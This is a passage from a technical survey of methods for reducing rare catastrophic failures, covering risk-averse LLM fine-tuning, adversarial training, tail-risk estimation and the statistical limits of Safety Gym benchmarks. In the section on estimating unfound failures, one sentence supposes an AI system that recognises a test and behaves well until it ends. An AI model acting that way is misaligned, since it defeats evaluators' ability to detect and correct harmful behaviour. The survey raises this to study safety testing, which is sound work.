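*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single reward and trains on the lowest-scoring answers, an approach based on CVaR. Like CeSoR, the method starts with whole batches and gradually narrows the training data, in this case to the worst 20% to 40%. The updates use PPO's critic as the baseline instead of the VaR, so they don't follow the exact gradient of CVaR.

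The experiments trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxic language. For the most negative reviews, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 before any fine-tuning. GPT-J scored −1.11 with this method and −1.51 after ordinary RLHF, based on a single run of each. Toxicity also fell, and the text became slightly less fluent.

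These are average scores on difficult prompts, so they do not measure how often the model produces a terrible answer, and the worst 20% is a much larger share than one in 1,000. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model across many risk levels, so that users can choose its level of caution without retraining. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) shows that CVaR objectives fit into a generalised form of GRPO. Neither method adds bad answers to a batch that has none.

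Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address that problem directly. As training makes bad answers rarer, the policy samples fewer of them, and their probability stops falling. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce bad answers. It aims at a distribution proportional to

p(y) e^(−βr(y)),

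where p(y) is the policy's probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly to favour low rewards. If one answer in 1,000 scores 10 points below the rest, then at β = 1 it makes up about 96% of this distribution. The program draws answers from the second model, reweights them to approximate the target, and lowers the policy's probability of producing them. An ordinary REINFORCE term keeps the average reward high. Importance sampling in the earlier section restored the original averages, whereas RePULSe deliberately gives bad answers extra influence.

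The first test used a small model, one prompt and answers of two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. The researchers then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts and counted the answers whose reward fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad answers, even though the policy received half as many updates. In a test on ten prompts, models trained with RePULSe also appeared to resist an automated attack better.

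Of the training methods in this section, this one comes closest to measuring rare failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second model finds few bad answers to learn from if the original model already behaves well, and that at a larger scale the second model could be dangerous if someone stole it. The method also depends on the reward model to identify bad answers. Like extra exploration, it would not help much with a rare outcome such as the shortcut's disaster.

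### Low stakes and high stakes

How much rare failures matter depends on whether developers can correct them in time. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, drew this distinction in a 2021 essay, *Low-stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do serious harm. Developers can then keep training on data from real use, fix mistakes as they appear and aim for good average performance. In a high-stakes setting, a single failure may be irreversible, so fixing the system afterwards is too late. A shortcut with a small risk of disaster is low-stakes for an insurer that covers a million trips, but high-stakes for a traveller who couldn't survive one disaster.

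This suggests using ordinary training to improve average behaviour and a separate process to look for rare failures before release. The second process is usually adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail and developers train it on what they find.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block a language model's continuations of short stories if someone got hurt in them. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes using a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those examples. On ordinary stories, filtering reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training did not noticeably change performance on ordinary stories, but it roughly doubled the time contractors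 needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs cannot make developers confident that a model will never fail catastrophically. Users may try inputs the testers never considered, or have more resources to search for failures. An AI system that intends harm may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

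A run of random tests without a failure does not rule out a low failure rate, and it covers only inputs like those tested. A directed search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate unless it tracks how likely each input was, as importance sampling does. Even then, the search must be able to reach every kind of failure.

The Center proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the estimate depends on this independence. If the same inputs activate all 20 features, the probability is 1%.

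One version of the idea approximates the activations in one layer by a normal distribution, calculates the resulting mean and covariance of the next layer's activations, and repeats this up to the output. Developers could choose an input distribution that makes the estimated probability of catastrophe high and train the model to lower that probability. This would extend adversarial training from single inputs to whole distributions. The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

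In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two groups of methods for estimating how likely a small language model is to produce a rare output. The first group, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the output and used importance weights to correct for the search. The second fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain random sampling.

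*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with outputs that have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At the lower end, random sampling would need about 100 billion inputs for a relative standard error of 10%. The paper's method searches the network's final internal activations instead of texts. Each output corresponds to a region of activation space, and the method estimates how often ordinary inputs produce activations in that region.

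In both studies, the rare event is that a particular token is the model's most likely next token. A program can check this exactly, but it cannot check for harm in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's proposal assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger, but the Center says it does not know how to build one. Until someone does, an estimate of how rarely a model causes harm will include the errors of whatever model is used to recognise the harm.

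## How the methods are compared and what the tests can detect

Most of the evidence on robot tasks in the earlier sections comes from two sets of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium. A simulator can record every unsafe step exactly, so judging harm is not a problem here as it is with language models, but the harm in these tasks is frequent and mild.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) presented its tasks as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks in the field.

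*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes 18 tasks with costs. A simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has an easier level and one with more obstacles. The simulator rearranges the layout before every episode so that an agent can't memorise a route.

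Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the usual limit on average cost per episode is 25, so a robot may be unsafe in an average of 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) and the four-legged robot for 100 million. They ran each method three times per task, with different random seeds.

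They recommended reporting the final policy's average reward, its average cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. An agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it. Their results, averaged over the 18 tasks and scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1, were:

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
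|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO is an older trust-region method related to PPO. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit and CPO did not, which contradicted the original CPO paper, although Joshua Achiam was an author of both. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO. They had also left out the network that the original experiments used to predict unsafe states. The Lagrangian methods gave up about two thirds or more of the reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned practically none, and meeting a cost limit means little when the robot has not learned its task.

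### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added new robots, tasks with speed limits and tasks for several agents, and tested 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. It kept the limit of 25. The table below shows how often four of the methods met this limit, using the published averages for 20 navigation tasks at the easier level and six speed-limit tasks.

| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit | Speed-limit tasks within the limit | Average navigation reward (PPO = 1) |
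|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0.36 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.40 |

CPO again earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and broke the limit more often. Ji and colleagues emphasise that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further to both sides of the limit during training, and that adding a PID controller reduced the time spent far above it. The counts show that steadier training did not lead to more final policies within the limit.

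Results also depend on the implementation. On the easier PointGoal task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.5 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' library and 0.77 times the limit in the library released with Safety Gym. On a task where a car presses buttons, CPO's cost was 1.75 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' library and more than three times the limit in two older ones. Differences this large between implementations of the same method make small differences between methods hard to interpret. The choice of methods can also limit a comparison. *GUARD* (2023), a rival benchmark, points out that Safety Gym came with only three safe algorithms.

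### Why a good score says little about disasters

Without a cost limit, PPO's average cost per episode on the navigation tasks ranged from about 33 to over 800. Agents on these tasks therefore have plenty of costs to learn from in each batch, unlike an agent on the shortcut.

Suppose a robot's average cost per episode is 24, not counting a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes. If the designer records the disaster as one unsafe step, it adds 0.001 to the average. If the designer records it as a cost of 1,000, it adds 1, and the robot still meets the limit of 25. The disaster would have to cost 25,000 to use up the whole limit by itself.

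A standard training run would also contain only about ten such disasters. The demonstration in OmniSafe's manual page, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, trains for only about 1,000 episodes, roughly two per batch. That run would contain one disaster on average.

Researchers often use these ordinary tasks to test even methods designed for extreme events. Gao and colleagues, for example, motivate their work with "black swan" incidents but test their method on Safety-Gymnasium.

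### How many test episodes are enough?

If a policy has a disaster with probability q in each episode, the chance that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the q for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the disaster rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes if no disasters occur. It takes about 4,700 episodes if one occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

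Published tests are much smaller. Ji and colleagues report ten "evaluation iterations" with at least three seeds. If each iteration is one episode, three seeds would give 30 episodes.

| Test | Episodes per method and task | Highest disaster rate compatible with a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, certainty equivalents | 10 | 26% |
| Ji and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | 30 | 9.5% |
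| Hou and colleagues, BCPPO | 100 | 3.0% |
| Sootla and colleagues, Sauté RL | 500 | 0.6% |
| Needed for a rate below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.1% |

The last two published tests pool five separately trained policies, so their bounds apply to the average of the five. For any single policy, the bounds rise to 14% and 3%.

A test that allows no disasters in 3,000 episodes is also hard to pass. A policy with a disaster rate of 1 in 2,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000. Comparing two policies takes even more data. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 episodes per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

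Ray and colleagues' ranking rule can favour the wrong agent when tests are small. In the shortcut example with an average-cost limit of 0.5, an agent that always takes the shortcut has an average cost of twice the limit, but it would incur no cost in 97% of 30-episode tests. In those tests it would appear to meet the limit, and it would rank above the half-and-half policy, which does meet the limit, because it earns 2 rather than 1.5.

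### What averaged curves hide

Papers usually plot cost over training, averaged over the episodes in each batch and then over several runs. If a batch of 30 episodes contains one disaster with a cost of 1,000 and no other costs, the batch average is about 33. Averaging with two other runs that had no disaster at that point reduces this to about 11, and smoothing over ten batches reduces it to about 1.

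Averaging over runs also combines the costs of different policies. If four runs learn the safe route and one always takes the shortcut, their average cost is 0.2, well within a limit of 0.5, although the shortcut policy has twice the permitted cost. Averages over tasks can hide violations too. On Ji and colleagues' six speed-limit tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 24.4, just within the limit, but its cost on the humanoid task was about 60.

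Reporting the worst run would reveal occasional training failures, provided there are enough runs. If training fails one time in ten, the chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three runs and 59% with five. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The violation rate is the share of episodes that exceed the limit. It distinguishes a policy that is always slightly unsafe from one that is usually safe but occasionally terrible. It is best reported with CVaR, which also reflects the size of the violations, though both measures need large tests.

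Costs recorded during training provide further evidence without extra test episodes. Ray and colleagues' cost rate covers all 10,000 training episodes, over 300 times as many as a 30-episode test. An agent that took the shortcut throughout training would have about ten disasters, and the cost rate would include them even if none occurred in the final test. But the policy changes during training, so the cost rate can't show that the final policy is safe. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a run with violent swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. Reporting the number and size of the disasters alongside the rate would help.

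### When stricter limits look too cautious

Few comparisons include average-cost limits, CVaR and limits on every episode together. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes all three. Its agents have to reach a target at the lowest possible cost without entering an unsafe area. For instance, a warehouse vehicle should reach the loading dock without hitting anyone and while using little battery power. Most of the cost in this problem accumulates with every step.

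Pan and colleagues compared their algorithm with Sauté RL, PPO with a CVaR limit, a method that limits average cost, PPO with a fixed penalty, and an earlier method for reach-and-avoid tasks. Sauté RL and the CVaR method were so cautious that they performed badly and in some cases rarely reached the target. The methods based on average cost did much better.

This result probably comes partly from the cost limit the researchers gave the competing methods, which was the average cost their own algorithm achieved. As in the earlier CVaR comparisons, the same number is a tighter limit on the worst episodes, or on every episode, than on the average. This may not explain everything, because the pattern also appeared in tasks without added noise, where costs should vary less between episodes.

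The result also has little bearing on the shortcut. Pan and colleagues say that strict limits work well for avoiding unsafe regions, where only a few states trigger the cost. A designer could therefore limit average ordinary costs, such as battery use, and put a separate, stricter limit on disasters. The study doesn't test how well this works when disasters are rare. It tabulates success rates against the earlier reach-and-avoid method for two tasks. Its own algorithm failed to reach the target safely in 11% of episodes in one task and 22% in the other.

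### A fair test of all the families

Some papers in earlier sections tested rarer harms. For example, Ciosek and Whiteson used a mountain car task, Pérez Mendoza and Godin studied extreme market outcomes, and Uesato and colleagues used a humanoid. Each of these papers compared only a few methods, using its own simulator and measure of success.

A common test could start with the shortcut example, where each use of the shortcut has a known 0.001 chance of disaster. Evaluators could estimate a trained policy's disaster rate by measuring how often it takes the shortcut and multiplying by that chance. For the half-and-half policy, 10,000 test episodes would give the disaster rate to within about 1%. Counting the disasters themselves would give an error of about 45%, since only about five would occur.

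Several versions of the problem would show different weaknesses:

| Version | Best policy | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original shortcut, cost weight 2 | Never take the shortcut | Ignoring rare outcomes |
| Original shortcut, cost weight 0.5 | Always take it | Too much caution after an early disaster |
| Original shortcut, average cost at most 0.5 | Take it half the time | Unstable or inaccurate control of the limit |
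| Shortcut that always costs 1,000, cost weight 2 | Never take it | Forgetting the danger of a rare action |
| Disasters only on visible ice, cost weight 2 | Take it except on ice | Failure to use a warning sign |

In the last version, ice would appear on one day in 100 and cause a disaster on one icy trip in ten, so an agent that always took the shortcut would still have a disaster once in 1,000 episodes. The tests include versions where the shortcut is worth taking, because otherwise a method that avoided everything risky would get a perfect score.

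The methods' limits would have to describe the same goal. For the third version, an average cost of 0.5 corresponds to a CVaR of 50 at level 0.99 and to a disaster probability of 0.0005. Methods that reshape the gradient could use a Lagrange multiplier. Sauté RL and other methods that enforce a limit in every episode solve a different problem, so evaluators should compare them with the safe route instead of the half-and-half policy.

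Every method would get the same number of simulated episodes, including any used to search for failures or train extra critics. In 100,000 episodes, a half-and-half agent would have about 50 disasters. A second test would use only 3,000 episodes to show how the methods perform when data are scarce. The same agent would then have a 22% chance of seeing no disasters. Methods that change the simulator's disaster rate need a separate ranking because, unlike the others, they can control the environment and use information about the true rate.

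Tuning could also undermine the test, since a designer who knows the shortcut's cost can choose the right penalty. To prevent this, researchers could tune every method on a shortcut with a 1 in 300 chance of a cost of 300, using the same number of trials for each, and then keep the settings fixed. Thirty runs per method would usually reveal a training failure that happens in one run in ten. The results should include the reward, the true disaster rate of each final policy, the worst run and the number of disasters during training.

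Methods that pass could move on to a robot task. A Safety Gym layout might include a strip of floor that shortens the route but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per crossing. Evaluators could again count crossings instead of disasters, while the usual obstacles supplied ordinary costs. Thirty runs of 100,000 episodes would take three billion steps per method, equivalent to 300 standard training runs, so it makes sense to screen the methods on the two-action problem first.
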